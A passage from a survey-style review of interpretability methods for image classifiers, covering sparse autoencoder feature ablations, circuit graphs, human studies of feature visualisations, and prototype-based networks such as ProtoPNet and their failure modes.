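| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
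| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

In VGG19 and ResNet-50, pasting in the least activating patches removed most of the activation, while pasting in random patches removed little, so the effect does not come from pasting in just any square. The evidence for the vision transformer is weaker because even its most activating patches did not raise the average.

Some units in ResNet-50 seem to use the absence of one class's patterns as evidence for a similar class. One unit that mattered for "Border collie" responded to Border collie patterns and was suppressed by those of the Leonberger, another dog breed. The team looked at only a few examples of this kind in detail.

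The skin-lesion experiment by Hesse and colleagues shows why this matters for safety. They put an artificial coloured patch in every benign training image and in no malignant one. They then trained a classifier with a penalty on any attribution from the patch to the benign score, a standard remedy for shortcuts. The classifier still learned to treat the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer, and it correctly classified only 17% of malignant images with a patch, compared with 88% of those without one.

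Penalizing the attributions to both scores raised the 17% to 43%. Hesse and colleagues consider the model largely free of the bias, because on images without patches it was as accurate on average as a classifier trained on unbiased data (81%). But the model still used the shortcut, since adding a patch cut its accuracy on malignant images by about half.

The pen mark that lowers a benign score is an example of this. The benign prototype would leave out the ink, but an image that minimises the benign score might show it.

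### Switching a feature off

Stevens and colleagues give a procedure for testing a feature once someone has found it. They encode the activity at a patch, change one feature, decode the result, and add back the part of the activity that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. They then run the rest of the model and compare the outputs. Because the decoder only adds up directions, all this amounts to

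x′ = x + (z′_k − z_k)·d_k

where d_k is the direction of feature k, and z_k and z′_k are its strengths before and after the change. Setting z′_k to zero switches the feature off, and raising it is one form of what researchers call steering.

Stevens and colleagues reduced a classifier's "blue feathers" feature for a photograph of a blue jay, and the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In a model that labels every part of a scene, suppressing "sand" changed the labels of sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels mostly unchanged. Both examples test whether a feature affects the output, and the second also gives some idea of how selective the effect is. However, the researchers found the features by hand and present their results mainly as examples, so it is hard to know how often such edits work.

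Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the same kind of effect and found it to be tiny. He trained a classifier to recognise 70 families of aircraft and picked eight features that seemed to correspond to parts such as landing gear or windows. For each one he took the 50 patches where it was most active, and compared blurring the image there with switching the feature off:

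| Change | Average fall in the correct class's score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur a wider region around the active patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region of the same kind | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Switch the feature off everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Switch a random feature off everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

The blurred regions clearly mattered to the classifier, but the features that pointed to them made very little difference on their own. An analyst who relied on the masks would have greatly overestimated the features' importance.

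Sharma suggests that many features share the evidence for a class. If so, switching off one feature leaves most of the evidence in place. The same problem arose with the horse and the watermark, where deleting either one alone changed nothing. The blur also covered up to nine of the 49 positions in the classifier's final grid, so it probably removed much more than the intended part. Eight hand-picked features cannot represent a dictionary of 8,192. Switching off groups of related features would be a fairer test.

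A single feature can still have a noticeable effect. In the 2025 conference paper *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues examined seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts. One was "freight car", which a vision transformer associated with graffiti. They identified the graffiti feature from one image and switched it off. Across the seven classes, such edits raised the average AUC, the chance that an image of the real object gets a higher class score than an image with only the shortcut, from 0.854 to 0.904. Overall accuracy fell only from 0.849 to 0.848. The experiment tests the effect of the features and, through the accuracy, part of their selectivity. But the researchers knew which classes to examine, and they chose images that contained the shortcut.

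### Whether another autoencoder finds the same feature

A feature may belong to one training run of the autoencoder and not to the vision model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five autoencoders on the same activity, each from a different random start. He matched their features by direction, then switched off a feature and, separately, its match in another autoencoder. The comparison is

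error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where δ is the change in the model's output from switching off the feature, δ′ is the change from switching off its match, and the sums run over a set of test images. An error of at most 0.25 counts as a pass. A match that has the same effect at half the strength would just pass.

Only 12% of matched pairs passed in a middle layer of DINOv2, an image encoder. The pass rate was 41% in a late layer of another model, SigLIP, and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used autoencoders with random directions, so chance does not explain the passes.

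Similar directions did not guarantee a successful match, and 208 of the 512 closest matches in the middle layer of DINOv2 failed. Two features can add the same direction but be active on different parts of an image. Comparing what the two features add to the activity was a much better guide, and predicted the wrong outcome for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first test images.

These figures may be pessimistic, since Li trained each autoencoder on only 4,000 photographs. They also concern the outputs of general-purpose image models rather than class scores. Still, an analyst who finds that an "ink" feature raises the malignant score should train a second autoencoder and check whether the closest matching feature in it also raises the score.

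### Side effects of changing one feature

A selectivity test must show that a feature changes the score it should change, and also measure what else it changes. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured these other changes in language models in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, so their figures do not carry over directly to image classifiers. They generated sentences with four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Judged by correlation, most autoencoder features responded to only one property.

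They then set the feature most closely correlated with each property to five times its highest normal value. Simple classifiers on the model's last layer measured how the evidence for every property changed. The selectivity score is

selectivity = |change in the target property| / Σ|changes in unrelated properties|

The average score was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder, so on average the intended effect was smaller than the side effects combined. The best feature scored 1.29. The formula is strict because it adds up seven to nine side effects. With eight, a score of 0.3 means that the average side effect was about 40% as large as the intended effect, which is still a lot for a feature that appeared to represent one thing.

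When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate results, so the side effects did not come from features interfering with one another. Two features can therefore act independently even when each changes several properties. The very strong steering might have made the side effects worse, and the experiment used simple artificial sentences.

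The effect of one feature can also vary from case to case. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang and Chatterjee (2026) removed each feature in many contexts and found that few features changed the output scores in a consistent way. An average effect could hide this variation. For example, ink might raise the malignant score on some slides and lower it on others, with an average near zero.

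A selectivity test on a slide classifier would switch off the "ink" feature, record every class score on slides with and without ink, and check whether features for cell shape also changed. If switching off "ink" also makes the classifier miss tumours on slides without ink, the feature represents more than ink.

### Replacing the computation with a graph

All the interventions above leave open how the network builds a feature and how the feature reaches the class score. Kim and colleagues try to cover the whole route. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activity between the layers of a vision transformer and treat the features as points in a graph. A connection from feature u to a later feature d has the estimated importance

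I(u → d) = (effect of d on the score) × (effect of u on d) × (u − u₀)

where gradients supply the two effects and u₀ is the median strength of u. Starting from the features in the last layer that matter most for the class, the method works backwards and keeps the features with the strongest connections to those already chosen. The result is a circuit, a small part of the graph that should account for the prediction.

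For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit contained green-colour features in layers 0 to 5, round shapes from layer 6, round fruit by layer 8 and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. This is a plausible story, and Kim and colleagues also tested such circuits on 1,500 images. Their main measure is

faithfulness = (score from the circuit − score from an empty circuit) / (score from the full graph − score from an empty circuit)

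If the empty circuit gives 1, the full graph gives 11 and the circuit gives 10, the circuit's faithfulness is 90%. For a standard vision transformer, faithfulness averaged 94.1% over circuits of different sizes, compared with 30.2% for randomly chosen features. The average was 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP.

The other measures were less decisive. Removing the circuit eliminated 99.6% of the score, but removing random features eliminated 78.1%, so a large drop is weak evidence that the right features are in the circuit. When the team switched off a circuit's features in one layer, the activity of its later features fell by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. So the connections are partly real, but much of the later activity seems to have other sources.

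This comes closest to testing the whole mechanism, but it covers only part of it. The graph shows which features lead to which, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain what the attention and feed-forward steps between them do. They also average each feature over all patches, which discards its location. A circuit could therefore show that a "pen line" feature contributes to the malignant score, but not whether it does so only when the line runs beside dense tissue.

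## How well people predict a model from feature images

The purpose of a feature image is to tell a person something about the classifier. Even if the image reflects real computations, the viewer may misread it. One way to find out is to have viewers predict how the network will respond to new images, then compare their predictions with what the network does. A survey from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines the benefit as

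explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The second term is needed because people can often guess correctly without any explanation.

Asking people whether a feature image looks convincing does not measure how well they can predict the model from it. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues asked participants how intuitive they found the synthetic images for three internal units, chosen because they seemed easy to interpret. The ratings varied widely and were neutral on average. Yet with synthetic images for other units, participants in the first experiment predicted the network's preference correctly 82% of the time. The researchers were often surprised that people had found the right answer and could not explain how.

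Some automated scores also measure how an explanation looks. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores the "clarity" of a set of example images, meaning how easily someone can see their common theme, and compares the score with human judgements. The images can have a clear theme that is not what the unit responds to, as in the earlier example of the cow on grass.

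### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues tested channels in Inception V1. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and the participant had to pick the one that activated it strongly. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with Olah's recipe. The team had included the photographs as a simple baseline, but they worked better than the synthetic images:

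| Task | Synthetic images | Photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, 10 participants in a laboratory | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| Two photographs, one reference image only | About 65% | 73% | Not tested |
| Two photographs, 260 crowdworkers | 65% | 84% | Not tested |
| Two occlusions of one photograph, 250 crowdworkers | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Random guessing would score 50% in every row. People who knew the field did no better than laypeople. The second row is closest to how an analyst would use a single prototype, and the synthetic image helped much less there than in the first row.

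Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage in a test on photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that users want to know how a network behaves on natural images. This is a good reply, but the result doesn't show what people learned from the photographs. They may have matched whole scenes without working out which part mattered.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Advocates of synthetic images argue that these images isolate what causes a unit to respond. Photographs of dogs nearly always show eyes and fur together, so a viewer can't tell which activates the unit, while a synthetic image might show only the eyes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* If people learn causes from these images, they should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph changes the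 unit's response.

The example trial in the instructions used a unit whose synthetic images show bird-like shapes. Participants saw nine of these images and two copies of a photograph of a bird, a dog and some water. One copy had a square patch over the bird, and the other had one over the dog. Participants had to choose which copy activated the unit more strongly. The correct answer was the copy with the dog covered, because the bird was still visible.

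In the main trials, a program tried every position for a patch of 90 by 90 pixels, about 40% of the photograph's width, and kept the positions that gave the lowest and highest activation. The patch had the average colour of the pixels it covered. Each participant completed 18 trials, one for each randomly chosen unit in Inception V1. These units were internal channels averaged over all spatial positions, not class scores, so the results apply to class prototypes only by analogy.

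The experiment involved 323 crowdworkers and two experts, who were the study's first authors. The analysis used 50 crowdworkers in each of five conditions, which differed in the reference images:

- nine synthetic images;
- nine photographs that activated the unit strongly;
- five such photographs and four synthetic images;
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch;
- no reference images.

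Accuracy was 67% or 68% with synthetic images (the paper gives both figures), 66% to 67% with the other three kinds of reference image, and 60% with no reference images. Only that last condition differed significantly from the others. The experts did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers, so a lack of effort or understanding can't explain the low scores.

The explanation utility of the synthetic images was therefore 7 or 8 percentage points. If a person knows the answer in a share k of trials and guesses in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1. This gives 20% without reference images and 34% to 36% with synthetic ones. With the images, people would thus have known the answer in about one more trial out of every six or seven.

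Each accuracy is uncertain by about 3 to 5 points, so synthetic images could still be slightly better or worse than photographs. But synthetic images did not show the large advantage one would expect if they isolated causes. Photographs also lost the advantage they had in the easier task, which fits the idea that people had partly been matching scenes.

The patches limit what the experiment can show. A fixed square may cover both the eyes and the fur, and earlier work on missingness bias showed that filled regions can themselves affect a network. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this effect and found that the network's five most likely classes before and after covering overlapped for 97.8% of the images, though this is a fairly loose criterion.

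### Predicting class scores

The MACO study by Fel and colleagues used a similar task but tested class outputs, so it is more relevant to prototypes. They recruited 191 people online in September 2023 and analysed data from 174, after excluding 17 who scored significantly below chance. Each person saw MACO images with or without the transparency map, images from Olah's recipe, or no reference images. The 57 trials covered 19 classes, including broccoli and Nile crocodile, in three networks.

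In a pilot study with 42 people, those who saw no reference images were right in 83% of trials. One of the two patches often fell on the background, and people could guess that covering the background mattered less. The team therefore placed that patch on another object, or on a different part of the same object, in the main study.

Fel and colleagues found that, compared with no reference images, MACO raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.69 with the transparency map and by 0.92 without it. If people without reference images were right 60% of the time (odds of 1.5), MACO would raise the odds to 1.5 × e^0.69 ≈ 3.0 with the map and 1.5 × e^0.92 ≈ 3.8 without it, or accuracies of about 75% and 79%.

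Accuracy with Olah's recipe did not differ significantly from accuracy with no reference images, but the other differences imply that the recipe raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.26. From the same starting point, that would give an accuracy of 66%. This gain is close to the one Zimmermann and colleagues measured in 2021, so the two studies agree better than the non-significant result suggests.

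MACO's gain is the largest in these occlusion experiments, but it's unclear what people learned from the images. The group without reference images did not know which class the question was about. People who recognised "broccoli" in a MACO image could choose the copy that still showed the broccoli, without knowing how the network detects it. The study had no group that saw only the class name, which would have shown how much of the gain came from recognising the class, and no group that saw photographs.

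### Whether larger models are easier to interpret

A larger network has more units, so each could perhaps represent one clear thing. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the two-photograph task on nine models. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

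None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. They did worse with synthetic images in every model where the team tested them, which excluded vision transformers because the team considered no existing method of generating the images sound. The results concern individual units, so a larger model might still be easier to interpret through combinations of units.

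Applying this test to every unit of GoogLeNet alone would cost around $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For a photograph q, it computes

d(q) = average similarity to the strongly activating images − average similarity to the weakly activating images

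The program is correct if d is larger for the photograph that activates the unit more. Suppose this photograph has average similarities of 0.7 and 0.4, and the other has 0.5 and 0.6. Then d is 0.3 for the first and −0.1 for the second, so the program chooses correctly. The final score is the average, over 20 trials, of the probability of being right, which is calculated from the gap between the two values of d.

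The scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units, near the limit of about 0.82 set by noise in the human data. The team also used the program to pick the easiest and hardest units in two networks that people had not yet seen, then tested 236 crowdworkers on them. People did best on the units the program had rated easiest and worst on those rated hardest.

The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. GoogLeNet scored highest, and models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). In an exploratory test, features from sparse autoencoders scored no better overall than the original units. The explanations scored were photographs, and the main analysis tested people on the images that activated each unit most and least strongly. A high score therefore means that people can tell these two extremes apart, which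 falls far short of understanding the unit.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have tried other tasks. Görgün and colleagues included human studies in their 2025 evaluation of VITAL and concluded that its images are easier to understand than those of earlier methods. VITAL copies statistics from real photographs of the class, so, as with MACO, people may simply be recognising the class. *ProDG* (2026), which generates prototypes without training data, combined ratings from 1 to 5 with a choice task. People did better than chance on the choice task with ImageNet, but less well with bird species that look alike.

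*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asked participants to name what a sparse autoencoder feature responded to and then predict its activations (a simulation task), rather than only choose between two images. The 21 initial participants first saw five images that strongly activated the feature, with each patch scored low, medium or high. The researchers later removed the responses of people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very unspecific. This is reasonable for testing a method, but the remaining results probably overstate how well typical viewers would do.

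The test covered only two features, one for bare branches and one for bodies of water, and took 25 minutes on average. At that rate, one person would need about 5,100 hours to test all 24,576 features in the autoencoder that Stevens and colleagues trained. Automated measures will have to do most of this work, with people checking a sample.

### How over-reading arises

Over-reading means seeing more in a picture than it supports. These experiments measured several things that could cause it.

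**People fall back on what they recognise.** In the 2021 occlusion task, always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave the right answer 63% of the time, without any reference images. Zimmermann and colleagues compared people's answers with those of simple strategies, and the closest match was a model that predicts where people look. People's answers therefore seem to depend partly on what stands out in a photograph, regardless of what the unit responds to. The experiment recorded only choices, so it only indirectly supports the idea that viewers name the part they recognise.

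People also agreed with one another only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was at most 0.40. If both answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.40 means that two people give the same answer 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was relatively low among people who saw synthetic images. Two analysts may therefore describe the same prototype differently, so it makes sense to have two people describe it separately in writing.

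**Extreme examples are easier to judge than less extreme ones.** In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the two-photograph task on two networks, using less extreme test photographs but the same reference images. When the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with synthetic images. The units that people had found easiest did not reliably stay easy.

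Choosing units by eye seems to affect the results less than critics had feared. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between units hand-picked for interpretability and random ones, although they tested only nine hand-picked units. Choosing units by an automated score matters more. In the 2024 study, the easiest units averaged a score of 0.99, while the hardest in the same two networks averaged 0.63 and 0.59, and human accuracy was close to these values. Showing only the units with the best scores will therefore make a network look far more understandable than it is.

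**An analyst's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy with synthetic images.** Participants in the 2023 study rated their confidence from 1 to 3. With photographs as references, confident answers were more often correct than unconfident ones for almost every model. With synthetic images, this was true for two models at most. Because the ratings aren't probabilities, they can't be used to measure how overconfident participants were.

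### What a modest gain is good for

An average gain of 7 or 8 points may still be useful for forming hypotheses, because a wrong guess about a pen line does little harm if the analyst then tests it. Results also varied widely between units. In the 2021 study, people did very well on a few units, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two patches differed more in their effect on the unit, so images may be most helpful for strong effects.

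This is a fair defence of looking at feature images, but it applies equally to photographs that strongly activate the same unit. Such photographs are easier to obtain and were at least as helpful in both tasks. Combining synthetic images with photographs did not improve accuracy in 2021. Synthetic images might still have an advantage if the available photographs do not contain the shortcut. These experiments can't show whether they do, because people chose between given images rather than proposing a fault, which is the task in surveys on planted faults.

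## Classifiers that compare an image with stored prototypes

Another response to unreliable pictures is to build classifiers whose explanation is part of the calculation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) did this in *This Looks Like That* with ProtoPNet, a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. They argue that explanations made after training, including synthesised class prototypes, do not explain how a network reaches its decision. ProtoPNet uses its stored prototypes in every prediction, so an analyst can see which comparisons produced the score.

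### How ProtoPNet computes a score

1. Ordinary convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of 7 by 7 positions. Each position holds a list of numbers (128 in some versions) that roughly describes one part of the image.
2. Each stored prototype is a list of the same length. The network computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and the list at every position.
3. It keeps the smallest distance and converts it into a similarity, s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
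4. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results to get the class score.

The bird classifier has 10 prototypes for each of 200 species. A much smaller slide classifier might have two for each class and divide the slide into three patches. Suppose that ε is 0.0001, and that each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other:

| Stored prototype | d² to patch 1 | d² to patch 2 | d² to patch 3 | Similarity |
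|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant: irregular nuclei | 0.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.40 |
| Malignant: crowded cells | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.69 |
| Benign: round nuclei | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.10 |
| Benign: even spacing | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.69 |

The malignant score is 2.40 + 0.69 = 3.09 and the benign score is 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79, which gives a 79% probability of malignancy. A person chose the names in the first column after looking at the prototypes, and the network uses only the numbers.

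Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, so that each training image has a patch close to some prototype of its own class and no patch close to prototypes of other classes. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest list of numbers representing a patch of a training image from its class. The third adjusts the final weights and pushes the weights between each prototype and other classes towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted to discourage reasoning of the form "it is this species because it is not that one".

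The design loses little accuracy. When ProtoPNet was built on six standard networks and tested on cropped bird photographs, its accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below that of the ordinary version to 2.9 points above it.

### What the design guarantees

The image can affect the class scores only through the similarities, so two slides with the same four similarities get the same scores, however different they look. Masks and attribution maps for ordinary classifiers offer no such guarantee. Each prototype also corresponds to a patch of a real training image rather than one generated by an optimiser.

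But the convolutional layers that produce the lists are as hard to understand as those of any other classifier. The design doesn't ensure that patches the network treats as similar also look similar to a person, or that the displayed patch contains the pixels that produced the match. In the example, a pen line through patch 1 might be the reason for its small distance to "irregular nuclei".

### Similarity that people do not share

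Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested ProtoPNet's similarity in two ways. They first took correctly classified bird photographs and searched for pixel changes, of at most 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, that would make a prototype match a different part of the image. In one example, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the photographed bird's stomach and still identified the species correctly.

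The search succeeded on 99.5% of 200 test images when the base network was ResNet-18 and on 93.0% when it was ResNet-34. The criterion for success was lenient, since moving any one of the five most similar prototypes was enough. Training the networks to resist such changes reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34.

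Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate noise is a known weakness of neural networks. Their other experiment is more worrying because it needs no attacker. They saved the training images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves traces that people hardly notice. The same could happen if a collection combined images from different sources.

The ResNet-18 version classified 80.2% of test images correctly when the species with compressed training images also had compressed test images, but only 44.8% when no test images were compressed. If its accuracy on the other 100 species stayed near 80%, its accuracy on the species with compressed training images must have fallen to about 9%. The network had evidently learned to use compression as a shortcut. Its explanations still showed matches between patches that a person would find sensible, and gave no meaningful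 sign that compression mattered.

Compressing a random half of the images during training mostly solved the problem. Accuracy was then 74.7% on the partly compressed test set and 76.3% on the original one. But a developer would do this only if they already suspected compression.

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, tried to repair the explanation by adding text that names the visual property behind a match. Their program makes five altered copies of each image, in which it reduces the contrast or saturation, shifts the hue, warps the shapes or smooths the texture. For each copy it computes

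importance = similarity of the original image − similarity of the altered copy

at the same position in the grid. To describe a prototype in general, it averages these values over the training images and gives more weight to those in which the prototype is clearly present.

People can easily misread a prototype. One looked like a webbed foot, but its hue mattered much more than its shape, and the closest matches from other species had red feet. Another seemed to show a red eye but matched birds with black eyes, apparently because of the light and dark stripes around the eyes.

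The text makes such prototypes less misleading but requires five extra runs per image. It is also hard to check, because nobody knows the correct answer. Nauta and colleagues report no significant difference between the values computed from training images and those from test images, but the p-values they give, below 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, would normally indicate a significant difference. The alterations can also overlap, since smoothing the texture may change shapes slightly.

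### Patches displayed in the wrong place

ProtoPNet displays a match by enlarging its 7-by-7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and drawing the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. This method assumes that each position in the map describes the pixels in the same part of the photograph, but in a deep network one position may depend on the entire image.

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues tested this display in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023). They hid the pixels it ranked highest, up to 2% of the image, and measured how much similarity remained. They compared the display with PRP, a method that passes shares of the similarity back through the layers to the pixels. They tested both methods on ProtoPNet and on ProtoTree, a network that arranges its stored prototypes in a decision tree.

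For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, hiding the pixels chosen by the standard display left an average of 98% of the similarity, so those pixels hardly mattered. Hiding the 2% of pixels that PRP marked as most important left 76%. PRP therefore found pixels that mattered more, but they still held only part of the evidence. Reducing the similarity to below a fifth of its original value required hiding about 7% of the image on average.

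A sound model can look biased if the display highlights the wrong part of an image. In the standard display, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes showed almost entirely background, compared with 0.5% (a single prototype) with PRP and 8.7% with Smoothgrads, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The true share is therefore uncertain but probably far below a third. The problem was much smaller for ProtoPNet, which used cropped bird photographs with less background to highlight by mistake.

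Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite earlier work showing the opposite error, in which the imprecise display hid a network's reliance on an irrelevant mark, such as a watermark.

Replacing the display requires more computation but no retraining. Another option is to change the training. *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), describes a penalty that makes the display for a whole image resemble the display when only the prototypical part is visible. Either change can show more accurately where a match occurred, but a correct outline around a bird's head does not show whether its colour or its shape produced the match.

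### What people learn from the comparisons

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with 50 crowdworkers per study. In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with the model's explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The team hid the species names so people had to rely on the explanation.

With ProtoPNet, participants accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, they accepted 66.0% and 62.8%. The explanations therefore made many wrong predictions look convincing, and those from ProtoTree barely helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

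In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the correct species. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On photographs that the models had classified correctly, participants chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with heatmaps from GradCAM, a method for ordinary classifiers. Building prototypes into the network gave no advantage here. The comparison is rough because the team had to simplify the explanations. ProtoTree can take up to ten decisions to reach a species, and participants made only the last two.

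Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the model's similarity scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the evidence of a mismatch is weaker than the paper suggests. Kim and colleagues treated a negative rank correlation as a sign of agreement and found −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Neither was significant, but the p-values are consistent with a sample of only about ten data points, so moderate agreement remains possible.

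### Showing several images per prototype

Viewers can rarely tell from a single patch what the network is comparing. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces each stored point with a ball that can contain many training patches. Every patch inside the ball gets the same similarity score, and the explanation can show several of them. If they have different shapes but the same shade of blue, the viewer can guess that colour matters.

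ProtoConcepts was about as accurate as ProtoPNet (77.9% against 78.0% with one base network), but the size of the balls requires tuning. In one version, with an initial radius of 4.0, only about 61 prototypes had any patches to show, and removing the empty ones reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%. With a radius of 4.5, about 188 had patches, and removing the rest did not reduce accuracy.

In the user study, which used only ten photographs, about 50 people per method saw explanations for the network's two most probable species and chose the one they thought the network had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, those who saw ProtoConcepts knew it in about a quarter of the trials.

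Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, in *EPIC*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2026, list results for newer methods on the same kind of task with birds:

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| LucidPPN, which separates colour from shape and texture | 67.9% |
| InfoDisent | 64.7% |
| ProtoConcepts | 62.1% |
| PIP-Net | 60.0% |
| EPIC | 55.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 51.5% |

These figures come from separate studies, so small differences between them mean little. Most of the newer methods did better than ProtoPNet, but even with the best one, people were wrong in about a third of the trials.

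EPIC, Borycki and colleagues' own method, adds prototypes to a classifier that someone has already trained. If v is the list of average channel activities just before the final layer and A contains the final weights, then

A·v = (A·U⁻¹)·(U·v)

for any matrix U that has an inverse. The program can therefore mix the channels into new ones without changing any prediction. It chooses U so that each new channel is nearly the only one active at its strongest point in the training images that activate it most, then shows five of these images as the channel's prototypes. This suits a hospital that cannot retrain its classifier, provided that the network ends in average pooling and a single linear layer. But unlike ProtoPNet's stored prototypes, the images play no part in the prediction. They only illustrate the channels.

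EPIC did not prevent people from trusting wrong predictions. In a study with 60 people, participants accepted 61.1% of the correct bird predictions and 70.6% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, they accepted 63.7% of the correct predictions and 55.3% of the wrong ones.

Methods that work well on birds or cars may also do worse on more varied images. *DisParQ* (2026) reports a study in which 120 people judged how consistently prototypes from three methods, including PIP-Net, showed the same part of an object. They rated all three methods similarly low on PartImageNet, the most diverse of the study's three image collections.

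### How many prototypes a prediction needs

Even with perfect patches, an explanation may omit prototypes that could have changed the result. In the slide example, the highest similarity is 2.40, for "irregular nuclei". If an explanation shows only this prototype, readers can infer only that the other three similarities are no higher. But if both benign prototypes also had a similarity of 2.40 and "crowded cells" had 0, the benign score would be 4.80 and the malignant score 2.40, so the same explanation would fit the opposite diagnosis.

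Adding the next prototype, "round nuclei" at 1.10, completes the explanation. The remaining two similarities can now be at most 1.10, so in the worst case the benign score is 2.20 and the malignant score is still 2.40, and the prediction must be malignant. "Round nuclei" is evidence for the benign class, so an explanation showing only support for the diagnosis would have left it out.

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, AAAI 2026) turns this idea into a general method. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about the network's internal comparisons, chosen so that every image with the same facts is guaranteed to get the same prediction. The simplest version adds prototypes to the explanation, starting with the most similar, until no other class can score higher even in the worst case.

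In tests of ProtoPNets trained on seven image collections, the ten most similar prototypes were usually too few to explain a prediction. The average number needed was 8.8 for handwritten digits, 24.9 for cars and 239.3 for birds. Wrong predictions generally needed more than correct ones, with averages of 140.6 and 12.3 respectively for cars. A large explanation might therefore be a sign that a prediction is unreliable, even if nobody reads the explanation itself.

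These numbers may overstate how many prototypes matter, because the worst case can include combinations that no real image would produce. Soria and colleagues partly address this by using the distances between prototypes to rule out some combinations, since a patch very close to one prototype cannot also be close to a distant one. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, this reduced the average explanation from 41.4 comparisons to 8.7. On bird images, the average explanation still needed about 671 comparisons for correct predictions and all 98,000 for wrong ones.

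Soria and colleagues accept that explanations this large are barely readable. The guarantee also relies on the network's own measure of similarity. If a prototype named "irregular nuclei" actually responds to ink, a formally complete explanation will mislead readers about the ink as much as a short one would.

### Shortcuts among the stored prototypes

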